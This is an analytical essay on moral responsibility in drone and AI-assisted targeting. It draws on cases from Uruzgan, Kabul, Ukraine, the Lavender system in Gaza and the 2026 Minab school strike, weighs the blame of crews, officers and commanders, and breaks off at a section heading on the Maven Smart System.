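Before dawn on 21 February 2010, three vehicles drove along a dirt road in southern Afghanistan. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)* (Geographical Imaginations), the geographer Derek Gregory describes the passengers as poor villagers, among them students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran and parents travelling with their children. About a dozen American special operations soldiers had landed in the area a few hours earlier to look for insurgents. They had intercepted messages about insurgents massing to attack them, so they had some reason to fear an approaching convoy.

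A gunship had been following the vehicles, but it left at 5:34. The Predator's pilot, at a base in Nevada, told his crew, "so it's us," according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The air controller had already stressed that they needed positive identification before anyone could attack.

A few minutes after the gunship left, screeners in Florida reported seeing at least one child. The crew doubted it, and one of them complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. As people passed the report along, they began describing the children as adolescents, who might be fighters.

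The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* recounts that the convoy halted at 6:15 and the passengers got out. They spread blankets on the ground and knelt to pray. The camera operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban, and the intelligence coordinator predicted that they would do "something nefarious," in a transcript quoted in Mother Jones' *What To Read This Morning* (2011). But Afghan villagers also pray at dawn, so the praying was almost no evidence that the passengers were Taliban.

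Later the convoy turned away from the Americans. The captain commanding the soldiers had seen its approach as a threat, and he still considered it a threat as it left. According to an account reprinted by the blog Dead Wild Roses (2015), he decided that the enemy was manoeuvring, probably with an important insurgent aboard, and gave the order to strike.

About three hours after the gunship left, two helicopters fired on the vehicles. Their crews had arrived late and had heard that there were 21 men of military age with at least three weapons, but had heard nothing about children or adolescents. They stopped firing when they saw women waving. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

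Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" any sign that the convoy was not an attacking force. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional," according to the Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. He also faulted command posts for not giving the captain evidence that the convoy was harmless. The American commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two, the military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported. The Air Force later said it had disciplined the drone crew but did not say how, and nobody faced a court-martial.

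Nobody had ordered the drone crew to dismiss the report of children, which was correct. The helicopters fired that morning, but the drone crew supplied the information the captain acted on. An attributionist, who blames people for ignorance that comes from a lack of moral concern, would blame the drone crew much more than the helicopter crews, who had almost no way of knowing who was in the vehicles. The captain is responsible for the order he gave, although the drone crew's reports had left him little reason to decide otherwise. He could still have asked why an attacking force would be driving away.

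### The car in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later, a strike cell in Qatar that was trying to prevent another attack mistook an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car around the city, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The cell had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, and Ahmadi drove one. When he loaded containers of water, the people watching thought the containers might hold explosives.

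In August 2021, a US drone crew watched Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul for eight hours, then fired a missile at the car outside his home, according to The Intercept (2021). The strike killed Ahmadi and nine of his relatives. The human rights group CIVIC lists seven children among the dead, the youngest two years old. CBS News reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time.

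The chairman of the Joint Chiefs at first called the strike "righteous." The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, after journalists had identified Ahmadi. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a new inquiry by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Said found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns," as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

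Said also pointed out that he had weeks to study the data, whereas the strike team had hours (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). That seems a fair excuse for missing a child on a screen, but it is a weaker one for misjudging Ahmadi all day. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said describes "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved." Thompson would reply that such a breakdown consists of things that particular people did or failed to do. Said left discipline to the commanders, who recommended none, and Austin agreed in December. The full report is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether some of the people involved deserved more blame than others.

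Said told reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which took place in a hurry and under a serious threat. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. The similarity to Uruzgan supports that argument. In both cases Americans expected an attack, picked out the people they thought would carry it out, and then interpreted whatever those people did as preparation for it.

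### Why hours of watching may not help

Confirmation bias is the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes. A small bias can do great damage if it affects every observation. Suppose that analysts begin with a 1% suspicion that a driver is a bomber, so the odds are 1 to 99. Over the day they see him do ten ordinary things, each of which is 1.1 times as likely if he is a bomber. Assuming that the observations are independent, the odds should rise to

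1.1¹⁰ ÷ 99 = 2.6 to 99,

which is a probability of about 2.6%. If the analysts instead treat each thing as twice as likely for a bomber, the odds become

2¹⁰ ÷ 99 = 1,024 to 99,

or about 91%. They have seen nothing suspicious, and after ten harmless acts they are nearly certain. Watching for longer would make them more certain still.

More surveillance helps only if someone gives proper weight to evidence against the crew's interpretation. In Uruzgan the screeners tried to do this, but the Predator crew could overrule them. Said recommended measures against confirmation bias, such as assigning someone to challenge the strike team's interpretation. That person would need direct access to the commander, or the team could dismiss her as the Predator crew dismissed the screeners.

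### Strawser's defence of remote weapons

In a 2010 article, *Moral Predators*, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies sometimes have a duty to use drones. If a military action is justified, he reasoned, the people carrying it out should not run unnecessary risks. A drone removes the risk to the crew, so a commander who sends a manned aircraft when a drone could do the job as well endangers the pilot needlessly. For much the same reason, a police chief with a bomb-disposal robot should not send an officer to defuse the bomb by hand. *The Moral Case for Drones* (2012) quotes Strawser's conclusion that using the technology is "in fact, obligatory," other things being equal.

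Strawser is not troubled by the distance itself, which he sees as part of "a long historical trajectory" of moving soldiers farther from their enemies (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014). Drones may also be better for civilians, because a pilot who is in no danger can hold her fire or wait for a crowd to leave. But Strawser makes this conditional, saying that drones can be morally preferable if they are "capable of being more discriminate" (quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*).

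The argument about risk is hard to fault, but it supports using drones only when the action is justified. The argument about care depends on how crews behave, and using a drone does not remove the pressure they feel when they fear for others. The crew of the Predator over Uruzgan were safe and could have kept watching, but they were afraid for the soldiers on the ground. The team in Qatar was afraid for the people at the airport.

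### Chamayou's objections

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou opens *A Theory of the Drone* (2013) with the Uruzgan crew's conversation. He thinks defenders of drones confuse hitting a target precisely with choosing the right one. He points out that a guillotine cuts precisely, but that does not help anyone tell the guilty from the innocent. The strike in Kabul illustrates the distinction, since the missile hit exactly the car the team had mistakenly chosen.

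Chamayou also argues that a drone operator can kill more easily because she sees her victims and they never see her. Milgram had suggested something similar about his experiments, in which participants obeyed less as the learner came closer. Dividing the work among a pilot, an analyst and a commander may also let each of them leave the moral judgement to somebody else.

The helicopter crews in Uruzgan are evidence for both sides of the argument about distance. They were much closer to the convoy than the drone crew but knew much less about it, so being nearby did not make them better judges. But they stopped firing as soon as they saw women, whereas the drone crew had explained away a report of children. Dividing the roles also did harm, because the screeners who saw the children could not stop the strike themselves, and their report had been weakened by the time it reached the people who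 could.

Two bad strikes are too few to show whether drones kill more civilians than the alternatives. The researcher Lawrence Lewis studied classified data from Afghanistan for 2010 and 2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by manned aircraft to cause civilian casualties. His finding counts heavily against the claim that drone crews were more careful in practice, although drones may have had harder missions. Lewis thought better training could help. Strawser could accept the finding, since he defends drones only where they are at least as good as the alternatives at telling fighters from civilians.

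### Stress and guilt in drone crews

Distance may spare drone crews much of the distress of killing, but watching someone for hours may create a connection that makes killing that person very distressing. Researchers have looked for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and moral injury, the distress that follows when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on emergency workers, traces the idea of moral injury partly to clinical work with Vietnam veterans.

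In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026), Xue, Sun and colleagues, who are doctors at Chinese military hospitals, cite a large study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months. They give 10% to 18% as the typical range for deployed combat troops. They also write that operators have PTSD about as often as some combat troops, or more often, but the figures they cite show a lower rate for operators.

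The difference could be smaller than it looks. A PTSD diagnosis normally requires exposure to actual or threatened death or serious injury, and a doctor may not count what an operator saw on a screen. Some operators may also hide their symptoms. Xue and colleagues report that the researcher Hernando Ortega, reading the criteria strictly, found no operators with the full disorder.

Pilots of manned aircraft are a better comparison group for drone crews than infantry, who face bombs and bullets as well as the experience of killing. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared Air Force drone pilots with pilots of manned aircraft and found no significant difference in diagnosed mental health problems after adjusting for factors such as age and deployments. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* compares 41 Israeli drone operators at one base only with each other, so it can't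 show whether drone work is worse than other service.

Xue and colleagues report that drone crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, and go over their missions more afterwards, though their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be no higher. This suggests that many operators feel responsible for what they do from thousands of miles away, and that distance doesn't make killing feel like nothing. It is much weaker evidence that they judge well, because an operator can feel terrible guilt about a strike on which she was careless, or about one that nobody could have known was a mistake. Strawser's hope of sparing the operator looks half right, since a drone protects her from physical harm but only partly from guilt.

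### Ukraine's first-person-view pilots

The drones that now do much of the killing in Ukraine are small and cheap. The Institute for the Study of War describes how the pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears a headset showing live video from its camera and usually crashes the drone into the target. Through the camera, he often sees the person he kills from a few metres away. He may be only a few miles away himself, and enemy drone pilots are hunting for him, so he doesn't have the safety that Strawser and Chamayou were arguing about.

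Terajima (2026) interviewed former Ukrainian drone pilots for *'Never look at the face'*. One of them, Dmytro Havinskyi, dropped explosives from drones until 2023. He said he would receive coordinates, fly the drone there, report what he saw and wait for the next task. His commanders chose where he looked, but he saw who was there. His rule was never to look at a soldier's face. That is understandable, and it need not make him careless if he still looks for a weapon, a wound or raised hands.

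The pilots reacted differently to killing. Serhii, who thinks he killed about 130 people, sometimes compares that number with his village's population of 300 or 400. Mariia called killing Russian soldiers "a joy," but she also described the excitement as a way of protecting herself. Havinskyi and Serhii both found the work easier than serving in the infantry. Peter Lee, who has studied British Reaper crews, told Terajima that trauma may affect pilots years later.

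A drone pilot who can see the target clearly loses most of the excuses available in Uruzgan. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* (Bellini, 2026) describes a strike that Russian military channels celebrated as an attack on enemy forces until independent monitors realised that the video showed a young civilian. If the pilot could see what the monitors saw, neither an order nor a mistaken report could excuse him.

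### Points for confirmed hits

Ukrainian units earn points for their hits and spend them on more equipment in an online government shop. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), and analysts in Kyiv check them. The government keeps the current values secret and changes them often, but Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), an article by the American military lawyer Ronald Alcala, collects values from press reports:

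| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 |
| Killing a soldier | 12 |
| Wounding a drone operator | 15 |
| Killing a drone operator | 25 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 |
| Capturing a soldier with a drone's help | 120 |

A unit can exchange 1.3 points for a basic attack drone, so killing one soldier earns enough points for nine. The points go to units, not individuals, and a tired brigade that is short of drones has good reasons to want the points.

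The point values are meant to change what pilots attack. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, says in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Euromaidan Press quotes his claim that raising the value of a soldier from two points to six doubled the number killed in a month. Officials had raised the value because Russia was sending forward more small groups of infantry, which probably also contributed to the increase in deaths.

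Some pilots think targets are assigned the wrong point values. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, complained to the Ukrainian news outlet NV that units had lost their incentive to hunt air defence systems and instead earned points for "the guy on crutches shifting between trenches." Another soldier told the BBC that units attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points.

The scheme awards eight points for wounding a man and twelve for killing him, which gives a unit some reason to attack a wounded man again. Such an attack can be a crime, whereas hitting a wrecked truck again is only wasteful. The law protects a wounded man once his wounds have left him helpless, as it protected the two survivors of the boat strike of 2 September 2025. This incentive is a reason to worry about the scheme, but it is not evidence that any unit has acted on it.

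The reward for prisoners, by contrast, encourages capture over killing. A kill earns 12 points and a capture earns 120. If a pilot is sure to kill a soldier who stays in the open, but would lose him altogether if an attempt to capture him failed, the attempt earns more points on average whenever its chance of success is above one in ten. A unit that cared only about points would therefore try to take prisoners quite often. In practice, somebody has to collect the prisoner under fire, and the points do not account for that danger.

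Alcala thinks the scheme is lawful because it rewards attacks that the law of war already permits, and says the videos could serve as evidence of crimes. But he warns that rewards may affect how soldiers interpret doubtful situations. The Washington Post describes one such situation from April 2026. A Russian soldier noticed the drone when it had almost reached him, threw his hands above his head and began to run. Soldiers who run away remain lawful targets unless they clearly surrender. The pilot had perhaps a second to decide whether the soldier was surrendering, and steering away would have meant losing a drone and possibly 12 points.

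Nobody in Kyiv ordered that killing. The officials who set the point values are more like the officer who wrote the rule for the checkpoint, since they influence thousands of attacks without seeing the people attacked. They are responsible for the overall pattern of attacks, including any on helpless men that the point values encourage, and the pilot remains responsible for what he does when he can see the man. Officials can also use the point values harmlessly. On 4 December 2026 the defence ministry announced five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones (Laichter 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

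### When the drone steers itself

Russian jamming often cuts a pilot's link to the drone just before it reaches its target, so Ukrainian companies sell small computers that take over for the last stretch. In a test described in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the pilot chose a moving car, saw a red flash when the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew the rest of the way by itself, which it can do over the last 500 metres.

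The trade publication DroneXL (2026) reports that such guidance was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025, with modules selling for around $70. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80% and lets less skilled pilots use the drones.

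A human still picks the target but has to decide earlier. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. A pilot flying by hand can turn away during that time if the man on his screen raises his arms or turns out to be a farmer. RBC-Ukraine reported that a drone with the new system can complete the attack even after the pilot has lost control. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot then has less control over the last 18 seconds than a sensor operator in Nevada has over a Hellfire. Without the computer, though, he might have lost the picture anyway, and the drone could have crashed into something he never chose.

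What the pilot can see when he locks on therefore matters more. If he can recognise an armed soldier at 500 metres, he knows most of what he needs to. If he sees only a shape, he can't rely on a closer look later, and he should not lock on merely because he expects the shape to be a soldier. Newer software makes this harder. A user quoted by Martyshchenko and Kuzakov of Radio Svoboda (2026) was delighted that the AI could find a target a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot might not see it. A pilot who attacks whatever is in the square chooses the target only by accepting the software's choice.

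Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. In the same article, Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. His claim is too strong for the pilot in NPR's test, who picked out the car himself, but it may be true of a pilot who relies on the square.

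UNITED24 Media also repeats drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said that ten drones flew towards Russian positions with no video link and instructions to attack whatever they found. People who later inspected the area with ordinary drones concluded that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only public evidence that the attack happened. If it is true, whoever launched the drones chose the area but not the particular soldiers, and knew that nobody could call the drones back if someone there tried to surrender.

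## Israeli officers who approved machine-generated targets in Gaza

A Ukrainian drone pilot can look at the target his software chooses before accepting it. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers say that in Gaza, software used phone records and other surveillance data to pick people as targets, and an officer approved each name after about twenty seconds. They say the air force then bombed the man's home, usually at night. The Israeli military denies much of this account.

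### How the systems reportedly chose targets

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Within days the Israeli air force had used up much of its list of vetted targets in Gaza, and two systems helped it find more. Sylvia (2025) explains that the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, helps build target profiles of fixed objects such as buildings, while Lavender helps build profiles of people. A person still has to approve each target, so both are decision-support systems, like the American military's Maven.

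Machine-generated targeting appealed to the military because it was fast. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new machine produced 100 in a day, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. An officer who prepared targets this way felt that his superiors judged him and his colleagues by how many they generated.

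+972 is an Israeli-Palestinian news site. In April 2024 it and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, published an investigation of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six intelligence officers. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes a procedure that went roughly like this:

1. Engineers trained the program on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so that it could look for similar people.
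2. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant. Frequent changes of phone number or address could raise the score, as could sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
3. The military set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names.
4. An officer spent about twenty seconds confirming that the target was a man, often from his voice.
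5. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the man entered his home.
6. If the expected number of civilian deaths was within the limit, the air force could bomb the house. For a junior militant, the limit was 15 or 20.

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. A senior officer, B., said that his superiors were always demanding more targets, and that on days when too few people scored highly enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

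### The military's reply and later reporting

In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied having any AI system that tried to predict whether a person was a terrorist. The IDF (2024) later published a longer explanation, last updated on 19 October 2026. By this account, an analyst must examine each potential target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

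Two American newspapers published their own investigations in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on New York Times reporters' interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Most of these sources were anonymous too.

| What officers told +972 | The military's position | What the later reports added |
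|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores people | It is a database and predicts nothing | Three people confirmed the scoring to The Washington Post |
| A high score was enough to make someone a target | Superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone | Three officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that a listing was enough in some units |
| The only check was that the target was male | Analysts must examine every target independently | The Washington Post heard that this was so at certain times, but that vetting could take up to five hours |
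| Up to 15 or 20 civilians could die for one junior militant | Commanders assess each strike individually | Kingsley describes an order of 7 October allowing 20, and the military admitted that its rules had changed |
| 37,000 names, 10% errors, 20 seconds each | No kill list exists | These figures still rest on the officers who spoke to +972 |

The military's claim that it did not try to predict who was a terrorist looks wrong. In 2023 the colonel who led the data science centre of Israel's main signals intelligence unit gave a lecture about a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. In footage that +972 obtained, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He did not name Lavender, but his description fits it. The IDF's current explanation omits the denial.

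The military may still be right that its written rules required more than a high score. Some officers told the Times they confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. According to the Post, analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. One person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said soldiers "sometimes cut all the work."

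The twenty-second check was therefore probably real but not universal. It is also unclear how long the practice continued. One of Abraham's sources said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with other sources' claim that the army approved general use of Lavender's list only about two weeks into the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test such reports without access to the systems.

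### Twenty seconds and ten percent

At twenty seconds each, checking the whole list would take

37,000 × 20 = 740,000 seconds,

or about 206 hours. One officer working eight hours a day would need 26 days. But The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they could have spent half an hour on every name and finished in under eight days. In practice they had other work, including the Gospel's buildings. Still, the length of the list did not by itself force anyone to stop at twenty seconds. The pressure came from commanders who wanted new targets every day.

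If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Not all of them died, because the military did not strike everyone it marked. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days. Officers told +972 that the army would not strike a junior militant in a high-rise building, because it did not want to use an expensive precision bomb on him. Nobody has published how many people on the list the air force attacked, or how many of those had been listed by mistake.

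The share of wrong names could have been higher than 10%, because lowering the threshold adds people with weaker scores, who are more likely to be mistakes. The rate also depends on what counts as a mistake, and the staff who checked the sample were looking for affiliation with Hamas. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said their training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The staff might therefore have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

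According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. An officer checking for a male voice would have missed these errors and approved the wrong person.

B. said he checked dozens of targets a day. At an error rate of 10%, if he approved fifty, he should have expected about five to be wrong. Assuming the errors were independent, the chance that all fifty were right was 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. He could not tell which targets were wrong, but he could be almost certain that he was approving attacks on some people who were not militants.

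### The software and the limit on civilian deaths

People set the limit of 20 civilian deaths as a rule of engagement. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, according to Kingsley, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to risk more than ten civilian lives for a junior militant, unless he was an immediate danger to Israeli ground troops.

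David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that "if things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules." He also warned against jumping to conclusions, since outsiders had not examined the systems. A rough calculation supports his point about rules. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the marked man and three civilian relatives, and that ten of the marked men are also civilians. The strikes then kill 310 civilians. Perfect software would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes and saved 40 civilians. The other 270 would still have died because the rules allowed strikes that killed a target's relatives.

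But the rule would have done less damage without the software. The military had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and analysts working by hand could not have found tens of thousands of them in a few weeks. The technology writer Brian Merchant told +972 Magazine that the problem was "what the AI lets militaries do."

Software also helped estimate how many civilians were in a house. +972 Magazine describes a program that started with the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents counted as having five. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza, some of them to choose targets, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

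On 16 November 2023, the Israeli military hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City in a strike that it said was aimed at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but 52 were inside at the time, and at least 42 died, by the surviving brothers' count. Because most of the neighbourhood's residents had left, the model described by Kingsley would have estimated that only a handful of people remained in the house. An officer using that estimate could have stayed within the limit on paper and still killed twice as many people as it allowed.

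An officer checking Lavender's names could have done more about wrong names than about the limit on civilian deaths. He could have listened to another call and discovered that someone else was now using the phone. He could not change the limit, which the military leadership had set, but he could have objected to it or held back a name when children were likely to be in the house.

The limit was also harder to recognise as unlawful than an order to shoot shipwrecked men, because the law forbids excessive harm to civilians but sets no number. But one officer told +972 Magazine that he was surprised to be asked to bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier, and that he called such men "garbage targets." Anyone who thought that had already judged the military advantage to be small, and it is very hard to see how a small advantage could outweigh the deaths of up to 20 civilians.

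### What the officers said about their role

B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He also defended the system, saying, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

B. has a point about grief, since an angry officer may see a militant in every young man. But people in the same state of mind decided how many civilians could die, and B. himself called the atmosphere at the time "vindictive." A program's lack of emotion offers little protection if the people who set its threshold are desperate for targets.

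Another officer thought it was not worth spending time on junior militants and accepted that some attacks would kill the wrong people. A third said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. He did more than approve targets, and his account suggests that relatively junior officers sometimes had a great deal of discretion.

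None of the officers quoted in these investigations describes refusing to approve a target. The closest thing to resistance came from air force analysts who, in November and December 2023, urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians. Internal assessments seen by the Times indicate that little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Some officers later objected by talking to reporters, which was risky because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. One said he decided to talk after the air force bombed a house at three in the morning. The target had been there at eight the previous evening but had since left, and two other families with children were in the building.

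In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast interview, Abraham says his sources range from people who feel guilty to people who see nothing wrong with what they did. Sources who feel guilty might exaggerate the wrongdoing, but those who saw nothing wrong had no obvious reason to invent the twenty-second check.

### Who is responsible for a twenty-second approval

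An officer might say that his superiors had already made the decision. They chose the threshold, approved the list, demanded more targets and, according to Abraham's sources, told officers to treat Lavender's results essentially as an order. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News in *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that twenty seconds made meaningful human input nearly impossible. On this view, the officer could not have caught a mistake, just as the analyst with four minutes per folder could not have found the clinic, and responsibility shifts to whoever set the pace.

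That is a fair defence against blame for failing to notice that a particular man was the wrong one. Thompson would ask what an average officer could have done in the same position, and in twenty seconds that is very little. It is a much weaker defence of taking part in the procedure. The analyst in the clinic case did not know that anything was wrong, but B. knew the error rate, which mistakes were common and that his check would miss them. He did not overestimate the machine, so automation bias is a poor description of what he did. Guerrero's argument about acting in doubt applies to him especially strongly, because over a day's work he could be almost certain that some of his approvals were wrong.

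Other officers in the same war also showed that a better check was possible, because they waited to hear a man talk about his role in Hamas. Similarly, some commanders near Kafr Qasim received the same order as their colleagues but let the villagers come home. Not every unit had the same time or the same superiors, so the comparison does not show that everyone who did less was to blame. But no source in these investigations mentions a threat that would amount to duress, though B. said that people shouted at him.

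Holding back a doubtful name would have reduced the chance of killing the wrong family, even if the air force replaced it with a typical one from the list and carried out the same number of strikes. An officer might still doubt that this would save anyone. "You have another 36,000 waiting," one of them said. But an officer who found several mistakes would also have had evidence to show his superiors.

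B.'s share of the blame does not reduce the commanders' share, because blame has no fixed total. They also knew the error rate, could have lengthened the check, and set the limit that probably led to more civilian deaths than the wrong names did. The commander who approved an individual strike may have known less. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so a commander may have wrongly assumed that an analyst had investigated the man.

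If the military's denial is true and its procedures always required an independent examination, any officer who checked only for a male voice was breaking the rules and cannot plead that he was following orders. Elish's moral crumple zone would fit such a case if commanders had demanded the shortcut and then pointed to the written rules. But the military has not publicly blamed these officers. By December 2024 it was examining hundreds of strikes, but nobody had been charged. Kingsley reports that it was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers.

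## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. As in Gaza, software had helped choose the targets and officers had approved them. But the mistake in Minab was easier to discover than Lavender's typical mistake about who was carrying a phone, which an officer could hardly catch in twenty seconds. The building had been a school for roughly ten years and had its own website.

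### A naval base that became a school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Abdallah (2026), in *Technological Warfare and The Human Cost*, cites a New York Times investigation that found the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, and that more walls went up around a neighbouring clinic in 2022. The school had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

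The school still stood inside the same outer wall as the base. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes it as one of more than thirty schools called Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree"), founded for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers on the base, and others came from local families. None of this made the school a lawful target, but the shared wall helps explain how someone could glance at a picture of the compound and see a single base.

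In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a report that Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times published in July 2026, reports that the tool had no link to the official database staff use to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, which still described a naval facility.

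### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran later placed the strike between 10:30 and 11:30. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission found seven detonation points across the school and the base. One missile hit the school's lower floor, and a second hit the upper floor shortly afterwards, by which time children had moved there.

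The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, and thinks the true number could be as high as 168. According to the Associated Press, 123 of the 157 were children aged 13 or younger, 26 were school staff, and five were parents who each lost at least one child.

The UN mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 boys and girls, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), although YAC News gives the mission's figure as at least 156. The figures of 157 and 123 match Airwars' list exactly, so the mission may have used that list, and the two counts may not be independent. Iranian state media said 168, and OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) repeats this as a reported figure. Iran used the number as a slogan, and its footballers wore it on their jackets when they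 arrived at the World Cup. Some news reports give totals of 170 to 180, perhaps because CNN took the 168 to be children and listed 14 adults separately.

### The Maven Smart System

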